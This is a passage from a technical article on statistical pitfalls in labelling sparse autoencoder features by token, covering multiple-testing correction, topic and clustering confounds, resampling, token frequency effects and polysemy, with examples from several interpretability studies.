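This symmetry gives an estimate of the number of false findings. If 11 features score −t or lower, probably about 11 irrelevant features score t or higher. The method uses the smallest threshold t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

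where q is the target false discovery rate.

The study used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M. It kept only the 512 most active features, because the method needs more examples than features. This doesn't bias the test, since it ignores the sentiment labels, but it excludes nearly all rare features. With a target false discovery rate of 10% (q = 0.1), the method selected 129 of the 512. The false discovery rate is an expected value, so more than 10% of the features selected in any one study can be false, although the paper says researchers can report 10% as the maximum.

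The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. The study approximated it with a multivariate normal distribution, according to its abstract, although its introduction says the method doesn't assume normality. SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, so a normal distribution fits them poorly. If a knockoff doesn't resemble its feature closely enough, an irrelevant feature may no longer be equally likely to score above or below its knockoff, and the false discovery rate could exceed 10%.

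The test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about sentiment beyond what the other 511 provide. A feature can closely track sentiment and still fail because a near-duplicate provides the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect a weak effect. "Noise" here means only that a feature adds no information about sentiment, so a perfect " bank" feature should fail. Using knockoffs to label features by token would require repeating the analysis with each token as the target, up to 50,257 times, and wouldn't solve the problem of rare features.

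### Associations that survive correction

All of these methods guard against chance associations, but an association can pass the strictest of them and still be trivial or result from something else in the data.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that distinguish GPT-2 Small's failures from its successes on a task. In each prompt, one person gives something to another, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts. For each of the 24,576 features in an SAE for layer 8, the researchers compared average activation between failures and successes, using Welch's t-test with Holm's correction at the 0.05 level.

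They preferred Holm to Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to read the description of every significant feature, so avoiding false positives mattered more than finding as many features as possible. With Holm, 146 features passed. Its cutoff started at about 0.000002 and had risen by only 0.6% after 146 features, so Bonferroni would have given nearly the same result. The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for the 146th feature would have been about 0.0003.

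The feature with the largest difference, number 17,491, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatically written description was about cryptographic keys. It was active on 45 prompts, the ones in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 and on 19 of the other 255. The feature was responding to the word "keys", which happened to be correlated with failure.

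The association with failure is far too strong to be chance, but it doesn't show that the feature causes the failures. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature from the model's activity on the 45 prompts, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features. Without the "keys" prompts, five features passed Holm's correction, down from 146. Part of that drop comes from having only 19 failures left to analyse, but much of the original list probably reflected the word "keys".

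They also repeated the analysis on prompts from five random seeds, including the original one. The model failed on between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts with every seed, but feature 17,491 ranked first only once. The ten highest-ranked features in the original analysis had almost equal effect sizes, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, so small differences between samples were enough to change which one ranked first. The association between "keys" and failure was stable, but luck largely determined which feature was chosen to represent it. Holm's correction can't prevent this because the other candidates were also significant.

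The single-cell study *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* shows the gap on a larger scale. It ran Fisher's exact tests on features from two models of gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05. It counts a feature as annotated if it has a significant association with at least one known biological group. By that criterion, 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 active features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527 were annotated.

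Those percentages count features, but the false discovery rate applies to pairs of features and groups. Geneformer had 336,067 significant pairs, so a rate of 5% would allow about 16,800 false ones. If each were the only annotation of a different feature, they would account for 39% of the 43,241 annotated features. The true share is probably much lower, since annotated features have almost eight annotations on average, but it could easily be more than 5%. Likewise, a 1% false discovery rate among feature-token pairs doesn't mean that 1% of the labelled features have a false label.

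Most of the annotations are probably real, but the study concludes that the features reflect which genes tend to be active together and contain little about which genes control which. It also examined cells in which other researchers had suppressed individual genes, including 48 for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. Suppressing a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the features that changed corresponded to the genes the transcription factor is known to control in only 3 of the 48 cases, and 48 uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would give about 2.4 matches by chance. An SAE trained on cells from more tissues matched 5 of the 48, and none of the original three were among them.

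In a language model, the counterpart is a feature that fires on a token because the two tend to occur in the same kind of text. Correction doesn't remove weak associations like the one in Pair B either. In a corpus of 100 million positions, Pair B's p-value would have more than 450 zeros after the decimal point, and multiplying it by 1.24 billion would remove only nine of them.

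## Token frequency, topic and repeated text as confounds

A feature and an unrelated token can overlap far more than chance predicts because text isn't uniform. Legal documents contain many legal words and also activate features for legal prose, so the words and features appear together.

### A feature for legal prose

Suppose 10% of a million-position corpus is legal text. The token " plaintiff" fills 1% of positions in legal text and 0.01% in other text. A feature is active at 5% of positions in legal text and 0.05% in other text. Within each kind of text, the feature fires independently of whether the token is " plaintiff", so it is no more likely to fire on " plaintiff" than at other positions in the same kind of text.

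| | Legal text | Other text | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Times the token occurs | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Times the feature is active | 5,000 | 450 | 5,450 |
| Overlap | 50 | 0.045 | about 50 |
| Expected overlap | 50 | 0.045 | 5.94 |
| Enrichment ratio | 1 | 1 | 8.4 |

The expected overlap across all text is 1,090 × 5,450 / 1,000,000, or 5.94, and the observed overlap of 50 is about 8.4 times that. Chi-squared is about 329. The expected overlap is large enough to satisfy the rule of five, and the exact p-value is below 10⁻²⁷, so the pair would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 1.24 billion tests.

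Narrower topics inflate the enrichment ratio more. If a token and a feature occur only in one topic and are independent within it, their pooled enrichment ratio is 1/w, where w is the topic's share of the corpus. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, the ratio is 1,000, five times Pair A's.

Precision is a better defence because a shared topic can't raise it above the token's share of the text on that topic. The feature's precision for " plaintiff" is only 0.9%, and topic can easily explain a precision of 1% or 2%, even when the enrichment ratio is high. In Pair A, 40% of the feature's activations are on " bank". No topic has " bank" as 40% of its tokens, so topic alone can't explain that pair.

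### Testing within each topic

The usual remedy is to make a separate two-by-two table for each part of the corpus, called a stratum, and to ask whether the feature and the token overlap more than expected inside the strata. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the gaps between observed and expected overlap over all strata k, and divides the square of that sum by its variance under independence:

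$$\chi^2_{\mathrm{CMH}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k (a_k - E_k)\big)^2}{\sum_k V_k}, \qquad V_k = \frac{(a_k+b_k)(c_k+d_k)(a_k+c_k)(b_k+d_k)}{N_k^2\,(N_k-1)}.$$

In the legal example both gaps are zero, so the statistic falls from 329 to zero. If the feature had fired on " plaintiff" 150 times in legal text instead of 50, the gap would be 100, the variance about 47 and the statistic about 212. The test would then correctly keep the pair.

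A matching measure of strength is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which pools the tables without mixing the strata:

$$\mathrm{OR}_{\mathrm{MH}} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/N_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/N_k}.$$

It is 1 in the original example and about 3.4 with 150 overlaps.

A stratified test controls for topic only as well as the strata separate topics. If a classifier identified half of the legal documents and left the other half in "other text", the stratified statistic would still be about 21, far above the cutoff of 3.84, because the second stratum would mix legal and ordinary text, as the whole corpus did. A "legal" stratum may also be too coarse, since " plaintiff" is common in judgments and rare in contracts.

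Treating each document as its own stratum requires no topic labels and controls for every difference between documents, including genre and author. The test works well with many small tables, but documents that lack the token or the feature contribute nothing, which reduces power somewhat. The test also adds the gaps between observed and expected counts before squaring them, so a positive association in some strata can cancel a negative one in others. Checking the larger strata individually can reveal this.

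### Words come in clusters

Even after stratifying by topic, a million token positions are not a million independent pieces of evidence, because words tend to repeat within a document. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how strong this tendency is. About 0.6% of the news stories he studied mentioned Noriega, the Panamanian ruler. If mentions were independent, the chance of two in one story would be the square of that, or about 1 in 28,000. The actual chance was about three-quarters of the chance of one mention.

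One of his methods was to split each document in half. In the Associated Press stories of 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of 56% of stories that had it in the first half and 0.7% of stories that did not. A word's chance of reappearing depended on what kind of word it was and had almost nothing to do with how common it was. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent, but a story with "Kennedy" in the first half had it in the second 27% of the time, compared with 5% for "except".

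The test's assumption is furthest from true for names and technical terms, which is a problem for labelling because these are the labels a researcher would most like to trust.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an extreme case. In 409 works of British fiction, male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times, all in one book, and female authors used it 169 times, 155 of them in one book. The chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between men and women, while a test that compares books instead of words gives 0.78.

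They then ran an experiment similar to Kilgarriff's with randomly divided texts, but checked several tests at once. They randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, tested 3,302 words for a difference between the groups, and repeated this 500 times. Because the division was random, each word's 500 p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were detectably uneven for 57.6% of the words with chi-squared and 65% with the log-likelihood ratio, but only 3.6% with two tests that treat the text as the unit. These percentages are shares of words with uneven p-values, not false-positive rates. Bestgen also used resampling to check chi-squared for comparisons between corpora, and found far too many significant results, even with a modified version designed to fix the problem.

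A stricter cutoff does not solve the problem. The chi-squared test exaggerated the significance of some words more than others, even among words of the same frequency, so it also ranked them in the wrong order.

### The design effect

Survey researchers have a simple formula for what clustering does to a sample. Suppose positions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between two positions in the same group. The variance of a group's total is then larger than it would be for independent positions by a factor of

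$$1+(m-1)\,r .$$

This factor, the design effect, arises because each of the m positions adds its own variance plus a covariance with each of the other m − 1 positions.

With m = 11 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 6. A million positions then carry as much information as about 167,000 independent ones, and dividing chi-squared by 6 gives a rough correction. For Pair B, the feature that fires slightly too often on " the", the statistic drops from 21.3 to about 3.5 and the p-value rises from 0.000004 to 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

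In long documents, a correlation far below 0.5 can produce the same design effect of 6. With 1,001 positions per document, r = 0.005 is enough.

In the formula, r for the overlap between an otherwise unrelated feature and token is the feature's correlation within documents multiplied by the token's. If either is scattered evenly through the text, the product is close to zero and clustering has little effect. The token " the" is fairly evenly scattered, so Pair B's true design effect may well be near 1, and its enrichment ratio of 1.2 is still the better reason to reject it. Clustering is a serious problem when a topical feature is paired with a topical word, because both occur in bursts.

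### Resampling whole documents

It is safer to estimate the uncertainty in the enrichment ratio by bootstrapping over documents than by using the formula. For each document we store four numbers: its length, how often the token occurs, how often the feature is active and how often they coincide. We then draw documents at random with replacement until we have as many as we started with, add up their counts and recalculate the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives a confidence interval. This takes little compute because neither the language model nor the SAE has to run again.

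Two pairs with 40 overlaps each can have identical two-by-two tables but very different intervals when documents are resampled. If the overlaps come from 40 different documents, the resampled overlap would mostly lie between 28 and 53. If they all come from one document, about 37% of the resamples leave that document out and have no overlap, while others include it two or three times, so the interval runs from 0 to 120.

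*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a bootstrap of this kind for comparing features from different SAEs. It resamples document indices and uses the same draw for every pair of SAEs, so the estimates vary together as they would in a new corpus. A faster variant gives each document a random weight instead of resampling, and applies that weight to every quantity measured on the document.

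Resampling can also produce a p-value, but the number of resamples limits how small it can be. The software page *Bootstrap Test* notes that the smallest possible p-value with N resamples is 1/(1 + N). With the 9,999 resamples it suggests, the minimum is 0.0001. We would need over 100 billion resamples to reach the Bonferroni cutoff for all 1.24 billion pairs. If we split the documents so that each feature needs only one test, 2.5 million are enough.

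Permutation tests instead estimate how much overlap there would be if there were no link. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) uses them to find words that are unusually common in one corpus. The tests need no assumption about how words are arranged within documents, and they work with almost any score, including ratios that have no significance test of their own, such as the enrichment ratio.

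We can test whether a feature and a token are associated by shuffling activations between whole documents. We cut the documents to equal length and pair the activations from one document with the tokens from another, keeping both in their original order. This removes the link between the feature and the token but leaves each as clustered as before. Shuffling individual positions would break up the clusters and just reproduce Fisher's exact test.

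That still wouldn't catch the legal feature, because a random partner for a legal document is usually not legal, so the shuffled overlap would be far below 50. To fix this, we can either swap activations only between documents on the same topic or rotate the activations within each document by a random distance, moving those that fall off the end back to the start. Rotation preserves the document's topic and most of the clustering. In the legal example, it would produce an overlap of about 50, like the real overlap.

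All of the methods above treat copies of the same text as independent observations. If 200 web pages carry the same cookie notice, and the feature fires once in it, on a rare token, we count 200 independent overlaps in 200 documents. To avoid this, we have to remove near-identical passages from the corpus first or resample all copies of a passage as a single unit.

### Common tokens shape the dictionary

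Topic and repeated text distort the count for a given pair, whereas token frequency affects which features the SAE learns.

SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error over all token positions. In a million positions, " the" might appear 50,000 times and a rare token 10 times, so the same improvement per occurrence would reduce the average error 5,000 times as much for " the". In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm argue that this imbalance pushes SAEs to memorise common tokens and short phrases. In three layers of a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, they found that reconstruction error was lower for tokens that are more frequent in web text. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens.

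They also fed tokens to the model one at a time, preceded only by a marker for the start of the text. In layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one token. This is easy to achieve by chance, since a feature that fired at random on one input in 35,000 would have a 76% chance of firing on at least one of the 50,257 tokens. A more informative measure is how well these responses predicted what the features did in longer text. Among the features that fired on at least one token, the strongest token was a correct prediction for 39%, and at least one of the activating tokens was for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all the features in the layer.

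Some of the remaining 24% did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe them as having richer meanings.

When they labelled the first 21 features of this SAE by hand, they judged that 9 were about a single token, such as "told" or "Pier", and another 4 about a set of tokens. The single-token share is 43%, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 24% to 63%. Even the low end is far above the 1.4% of GPT-2 Small features that Cho and colleagues counted as single-token before they required complete words. Cho and colleagues' criterion requires a large gap between the two highest activations, which a person reading examples does not require.

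Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE the token for free. They add a table with one learned vector for each token t in the vocabulary, and the decoder starts from that vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + W_{\text{lookup}}(t) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The encoder stays the same. The table already supplies the token's own contribution, so the features can represent the context.

In every SAE with such a table, fewer than 5% of features activated on any single token. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 76%, because the later experiment seems to have counted only strong activations. SAEs trained in the same way but without the table are a more reliable comparison. Far fewer features in the SAEs with the table had encoder weights resembling any single token's activity. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each SAE without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 for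 single tokens to 5 for deep meanings, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The features fitted their descriptions more consistently in the first case and slightly less consistently in the second. They warn that the samples are small. The forum post that accompanied *Tokenized SAEs* adds that 10% to 50% of the new features in the GPT-2 layers they checked were dead, meaning that they never fired and so couldn't count as token features either.

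The share of an SAE's features that we can name after a token partly reflects how often tokens occur in the training text and how large the dictionary is, since Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in larger SAEs respond to fewer tokens. A high share is therefore not a sign of a good SAE. Ranking SAEs by this share would put those with a lookup table near the bottom, even though people who read their features found them about as coherent as those of other SAEs and more interesting.

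It doesn't follow that token features are artefacts of the SAE. Even in the later layers of Gemma 2B, a larger model, the activity at the end of a prompt was closest to that of its last token alone, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 256,000. Token identity is a large part of what the model's activity contains, and an SAE that ignored it would be a poor one. (A count on a model with random weights would help to show how much of this the language model had to learn.)

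The relationship with frequency is also nonlinear. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that 66.5% of single-token features were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 5.7% were for the 1,000 most common. Among polysemantic features, the shares were 26.7% and 20.4%. They suggest that mid-frequency tokens are common enough to get their own features, while the meaning of function words depends too much on context.

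But the top 1,000 tokens are only 2% of the vocabulary, so 5.7% is nearly three times their share. The middle group has 3.7 times its share, and all rarer tokens have about a third of theirs. Per token, very common words are therefore represented almost as well as mid-frequency ones, while rare tokens are underrepresented. An enrichment cutoff has the opposite bias because common tokens have a lower maximum enrichment ratio, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

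### Comparing features that fire equally often

Frequency also confounds comparisons between groups of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares features that reappear when an SAE is retrained from another random seed with features that don't. Descriptions of the unstable features more often mention surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or word fragments. But these features also fire less often on average, so we have fewer examples to base their descriptions on. Unless we compare features with similar firing rates, it is hard to tell whether the descriptions differ because of instability or because of frequency.

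Zhang and Wang compared an SAE's dominant features, those that supply the largest share of its total activation on a typical input, with the rest. To score a feature, one language model writes a description of it, and a second uses the description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. On average, the most dominant quarter of an SAE's features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, so the features that matter most to the reconstruction seem slightly less monosemantic.

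Dominant features also fire much more often, which could have produced the gap. Zhang and Wang therefore paired each dominant feature with the feature from the rest of the same SAE that was closest to it in firing-frequency rank, using no feature twice. They set three limits on how far apart the ranks could be:

| Maximum difference in rank | Dominant features with a match | Remaining difference in firing frequency, in standard deviations | Gap in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
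|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

Matching widened the gap slightly, when it should have shrunk it towards zero if firing frequency explained it. Every interval excludes zero. However, the gap is only about two points, and almost half of the dominant features drop out at the strictest limit, so the last row covers a somewhat different set of features from the first.

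Zhang and Wang acknowledge that they matched features on firing frequency but not on type, so the dominant features could still differ from their partners in how much they respond to syntax, position or meaning. They also didn't match the frequency of the tokens the features fire on. A feature that fires 1,000 times on " the" would count as a perfect match for one that fires 1,000 times across forty rare names. To compare token-labelled features, we would want to match both frequencies, because each affects whether a feature gets a label.

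Matching can also hide a difference. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies SAEs for a model that predicts protein shapes, found no difference in an early comparison of the most and least stable features, matched on firing frequency. This was because the matching had drawn both groups from frequently firing features, hardly any of which were clearly interpretable. The study then divided the features into bands by firing frequency and concentrated on the lower ones. Reporting results separately for each band would reveal this kind of problem, which a single matched average hides.

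## Whether the feature encodes the token, its context or a concept

A feature can co-occur with " bank" in thousands of separate documents, on every topic, and the label "bank" can still be wrong. The counts concern where the feature fires, while the label is about what it represents. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four steps:

1. The feature fires on " bank" far more often than chance predicts.
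2. It fires there because the token is " bank".
3. " bank" stands for one concept.
4. The feature therefore encodes that concept.

A significance test and an enrichment ratio support only the first step. Even if the first three statements were all true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a feature that only detects the string " bank" would satisfy them without representing anything about banks.

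Here are four possible features that all fire on " bank" in an article about money:

| The feature responds to | " bank" in a financial article | " bank" in a text about rivers | " lender" in a financial article | " quarterly" in a financial article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string " bank" | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| " bank" in financial text | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| The concept of a financial institution | Fires | Silent | Fires | Silent |
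| Financial text | Fires | Silent | Fires | Fires |

A two-by-two table for " bank" combines the first two columns and puts the other two under "token absent", so all four features would co-occur with " bank" more often than chance predicts. Precision helps identify the features in the last two rows, because they also fire on other tokens, but it may not separate the features in the first two rows, which can both have a precision of 100%.

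### Tokens in context

Features like the one in the second row are common. Bricken and colleagues called them token-in-context features, and their examples include "the" in mathematical text and "<" in HTML. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts.

As with the apostrophe features, a token count would give all of these features the same label and the wrong idea of why they fire. Each feature needs the token to fire, but something else determines which occurrences activate it.

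Low recall for a token is a hint that the feature encodes the token in a particular context. If a feature fires on 1% of the occurrences of " the", there must be some difference between those and the other 99%. But the difference may not be a meaningful context, because feature absorption also lowers recall.

To find out, we can restrict the table to the token's own occurrences and check where among them the feature fires. Pair A's feature fires on 400 of the 2,000 occurrences of " bank". Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 are in financial text:

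| Occurrences of " bank" | Financial text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 390 | 10 | 400 |
| Feature inactive | 810 | 790 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

If context made no difference, we would expect 240 of the 400 activations to be in financial text. There are 390. The conditional enrichment ratio compares the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{token, active})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{token})} = \frac{390/400}{1200/2000} \approx 1.6 .$$

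The ratio looks small only because it can't exceed 1.67 when 60% of the occurrences are in financial text. The odds ratio, which has no upper limit, is 38. So " bank" in financial text is clearly a better label than " bank" alone, although the feature doesn't fire on 810 of the 1,200 occurrences that fit that label.

It matters that the comparison is with other occurrences of " bank" and not with the whole corpus. The enrichment for a token and a context together is the product of two ratios:

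$$\frac{P(\text{token, context}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{token, context})} = \frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{active})}{P(\text{token})} \times \frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{token, active})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{token})} .$$

For Pair A that is 200 × 1.625, or 325. The feature is 325 times enriched for " bank" in financial text, but nearly all of that enrichment comes from the token. A feature that fired on " bank" in all kinds of text would still score 200.

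### Conditional enrichment in a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used conditional enrichment to check descriptions of SAE features. Proteins suit this kind of test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common types, so the amino acid at each position serves as the token. Biologists have also recorded what many positions do, such as binding a metal, and these existing records supply the contexts.

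A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, such as that it fires on cysteine where it binds zinc. The researchers then tested the amino acid and the context separately for the 17 features that had passed an earlier interpretability test. They counted a feature as firing when its activation reached 60% of its maximum.

The amino acid was correct for all 17 features, with enrichment ratios from 6.1 to 84.9. This is unsurprising, since the language model had been shown which positions activated each feature. The context could be tested for 16 features and was supported for 11, where the 95% confidence interval for the conditional enrichment was entirely above 1. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole proteins.

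The clearest success was a feature for the amino acid histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids found in enzymes called kinases. The corpus contained about 4,900 histidines, 23 of them in the motif. The feature fired on 17 histidines and nothing else, and nine of the 17 were in the motif. If it fired on 17 histidines at random, we would expect about 0.08 to be in the motif, so the conditional enrichment is 114. Measured against all amino acids, the enrichment would be 4,516, but a factor of about 40 comes from firing only on histidine.

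Another feature, described as "isolated" cysteine, had an enrichment for isolated cysteines of 68.5 against all amino acids but only 1.28 among cysteines. The larger number is misleading because the feature responds to cysteines in general, with only a slight preference for isolated ones.

The study found seven graded features, which fired strongly on their amino acid in some places and weakly in many others. The other ten features were context-restricted, firing on at most 18% of their amino acid's occurrences even with the threshold lowered to 30% of the maximum. When tested, the context held up for nine of the ten context-restricted features, but for only two of the six graded features where it could be tested.

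Those figures understate the difference, because "held up" required only that the enrichment be reliably above 1. The two graded features that held up had conditional enrichments of 1.13 and 1.28, while the nine context-restricted ones ranged from 1.62 to 114. If we also required a ratio of at least 2, eight of the ten context-restricted features and none of the graded ones would pass.

One graded feature was described as firing on proline at structural boundaries, but it fired on 86.5% of all prolines in the corpus. Conditional enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the feature's recall, so this feature could score at most 1.16 and could hardly have passed. It scored 0.94. The label "proline" suits this feature better than the more detailed description.

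The comparison covered only seventeen features, and the researchers defined the two groups using the same features they then compared. Two of the five descriptions that failed may still be correct, because their features had only four and seven activations in the claimed context. The language model that wrote the descriptions was shown some of the biological annotations, but removing the proteins it was shown changed none of the verdicts.

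An earlier stage of the same study helps explain how unsupported contexts get into descriptions. A language model was given four protein segments that activated a feature and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that used only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. Features could therefore pass the interpretability test on their amino acid alone, whatever context their descriptions mentioned.

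Automatic descriptions of text features could have the same weakness. If a description reads "the word 'bank' in discussions of interest rates", examples of " bank" will seem to confirm it whether or not the feature depends on interest rates being discussed. Testing only on occurrences of " bank" would show whether it does, but this requires a way to identify the context, and text corpora seldom have annotations as detailed as those for proteins.

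### Words with several meanings

The third step of the argument, that the token stands for one concept, is false for " bank", so a feature that fires equally on every " bank" can't be a feature for financial institutions.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a collection in which people had marked each word's meaning. For each word, they chose two clearly different meanings, with about ten sentences for each.

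They first tested ordinary neurons in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, neuron activity was more similar for the same word used with different meanings in two sentences than for different words with the same meaning. They also selected the neurons that fired most consistently and specifically for a given word, much as we would when labelling features by token. In GPT-2 Small, 67.3% of these neurons were "sense-blind", meaning that their average activations for the word's two meanings differed by less than half a standard deviation. Only 0.1% differed by more than two. Selecting neurons by word alone therefore finds mostly neurons that do not distinguish the word's meanings.

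An SAE feature counted as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the word's meanings. In an SAE with about 32,000 features for GPT-2 Small, 18% to 32% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer. With four times as many features, the range was 22% to 33%, so adding features didn't solve the problem.

The other 68% to 82% do not necessarily separate the meanings, because a feature can respond slightly differently to the two without being much use for telling them apart. The samples are also small. With ten sentences per meaning, a feature whose true averages differ by 0.8 standard deviations would be labelled sense-blind about a quarter of the time, and a feature whose true averages are equal would fail to get that label about as often.

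Some of these features lack the context needed to identify a word's meaning. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "bank" in "The bank was slippery after the flood", the only context it has is "The". A feature at that position could represent the right meaning only by a guess. This may partly explain why, among ordinary neurons, the effect of sharing a word fell more steeply with depth in the two bidirectional models.

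Ait Hou and Hwa also accept that a sense-blind neuron may usefully represent a word before the model has worked out its meaning. They object, I think rightly, to counting such a neuron as evidence that the network has encoded two unrelated concepts in one neuron. A feature that fires on every " bank" is monosemantic only if we count the string, rather than each of its meanings, as a concept. "Fires on the token ' bank'" is a good label for it, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the feature represents finance.

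A sense-blind feature isn't necessarily a token feature either. Ait Hou and Hwa found that feature 5,132 was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and concluded that it encodes the form of words and not a coherent concept. But the feature fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it would be active for both meanings of many words whatever it represents. This firing rate also limits its enrichment ratio with any token to about 2.1. It is probably not a feature for any particular word form, and we would need other evidence to find out what it does encode.

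*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to compare how well different SAEs separate meanings. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half the meanings differ, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space. For each pair, the benchmark checks whether the feature with the highest activation on the word is the same in both sentences. Ideally, it would be the same when the word has the same meaning and different otherwise.

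Larger dictionaries did better, up to a point. A word's different meanings also had different top features more often in deeper layers than in early ones, and more often in the output of the attention mechanism than in other parts of the same layer. Attention brings in information from earlier words, so these results fit the idea that the model builds up a word's meaning gradually from its context.

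Their comparison of SAE designs is harder to interpret. They ranked three activation functions by F1 score, and the standard ReLU scored higher than the newer JumpReLU and TopK. Recall was the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and precision was the share of pairs with the same top feature that had the same meaning. But an SAE that always had the same top feature for " space", whatever its meaning, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67. An SAE that was right on 60% of same-meaning pairs and 60% of different-meaning pairs would score only 0.60. An SAE can therefore have a higher F1 score even though it distinguishes meanings less well. The result for deeper layers needs a similar check, because the top feature could also differ between sentences for reasons unrelated to meaning.

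Looking only at the top feature also ignores that an SAE could represent a word with several features at once. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Ait Hou and Hwa found that a word activated about 34 features on average, about 10 of them sense-blind. The strongest could be a feature for the string " space" while a weaker one encodes the meaning. The benchmark would then score the SAE as failing to separate the meanings, even though the weaker feature contains that information.

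### Cue words and reasoning

Tokens are the least reliable evidence of a concept when the concept is abstract. Words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are more common in step-by-step reasoning than in other text, so a feature for "wait" would look like a reasoning feature in a comparison of the two kinds of text.

Ma and colleagues tested whether this happens. They began as many earlier studies had, by looking for features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Their reasoning text came from a collection of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning. Their ordinary text came from a large collection of mostly web text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. In each setting they kept the 100 features with the largest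 standardised difference between reasoning and ordinary text.

Next, they found the tokens in the reasoning text on which each feature had the highest average activation. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary passages, either at the start, spread throughout or in place of random words. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. If the feature's activation rises, the inserted text can trigger it without any reasoning present.

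Comparing passages that are identical except for the inserted tokens tests the second step of the argument directly. Conditional enrichment and stratified tests can only compare existing passages, which may differ in unmeasured ways.

Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the largest effect that any of the insertions produced. A rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations made it token-driven, and a rise of at least 0.2 made it at least weakly token-driven, provided that the rise was statistically significant. The results varied a lot between models:

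| Features tested | Driven by tokens at least weakly | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments: Gemma-3 and a DeepSeek model, 14 settings | 45% to 90% | 23% to 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 settings | 67% to 83% | 26% to 37% |
| Gemma-2, 4 settings | 43% to 56% | 1% to 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, features selected by frequency ratio | 96% | 65% |

The method in the last row is the closest to labelling by enrichment, because it selects features by how much more often they fire on one kind of text than on another.

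The Gemma-2 results are much weaker than the headline figure of 45% to 90% suggests. About half of the features responded, but hardly any responded strongly. The classification is also lenient because it uses each feature's best result from several kinds of insertion. In one setting, putting the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for 69.7% of the features. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from those particular tokens rather than from disrupting the passage.

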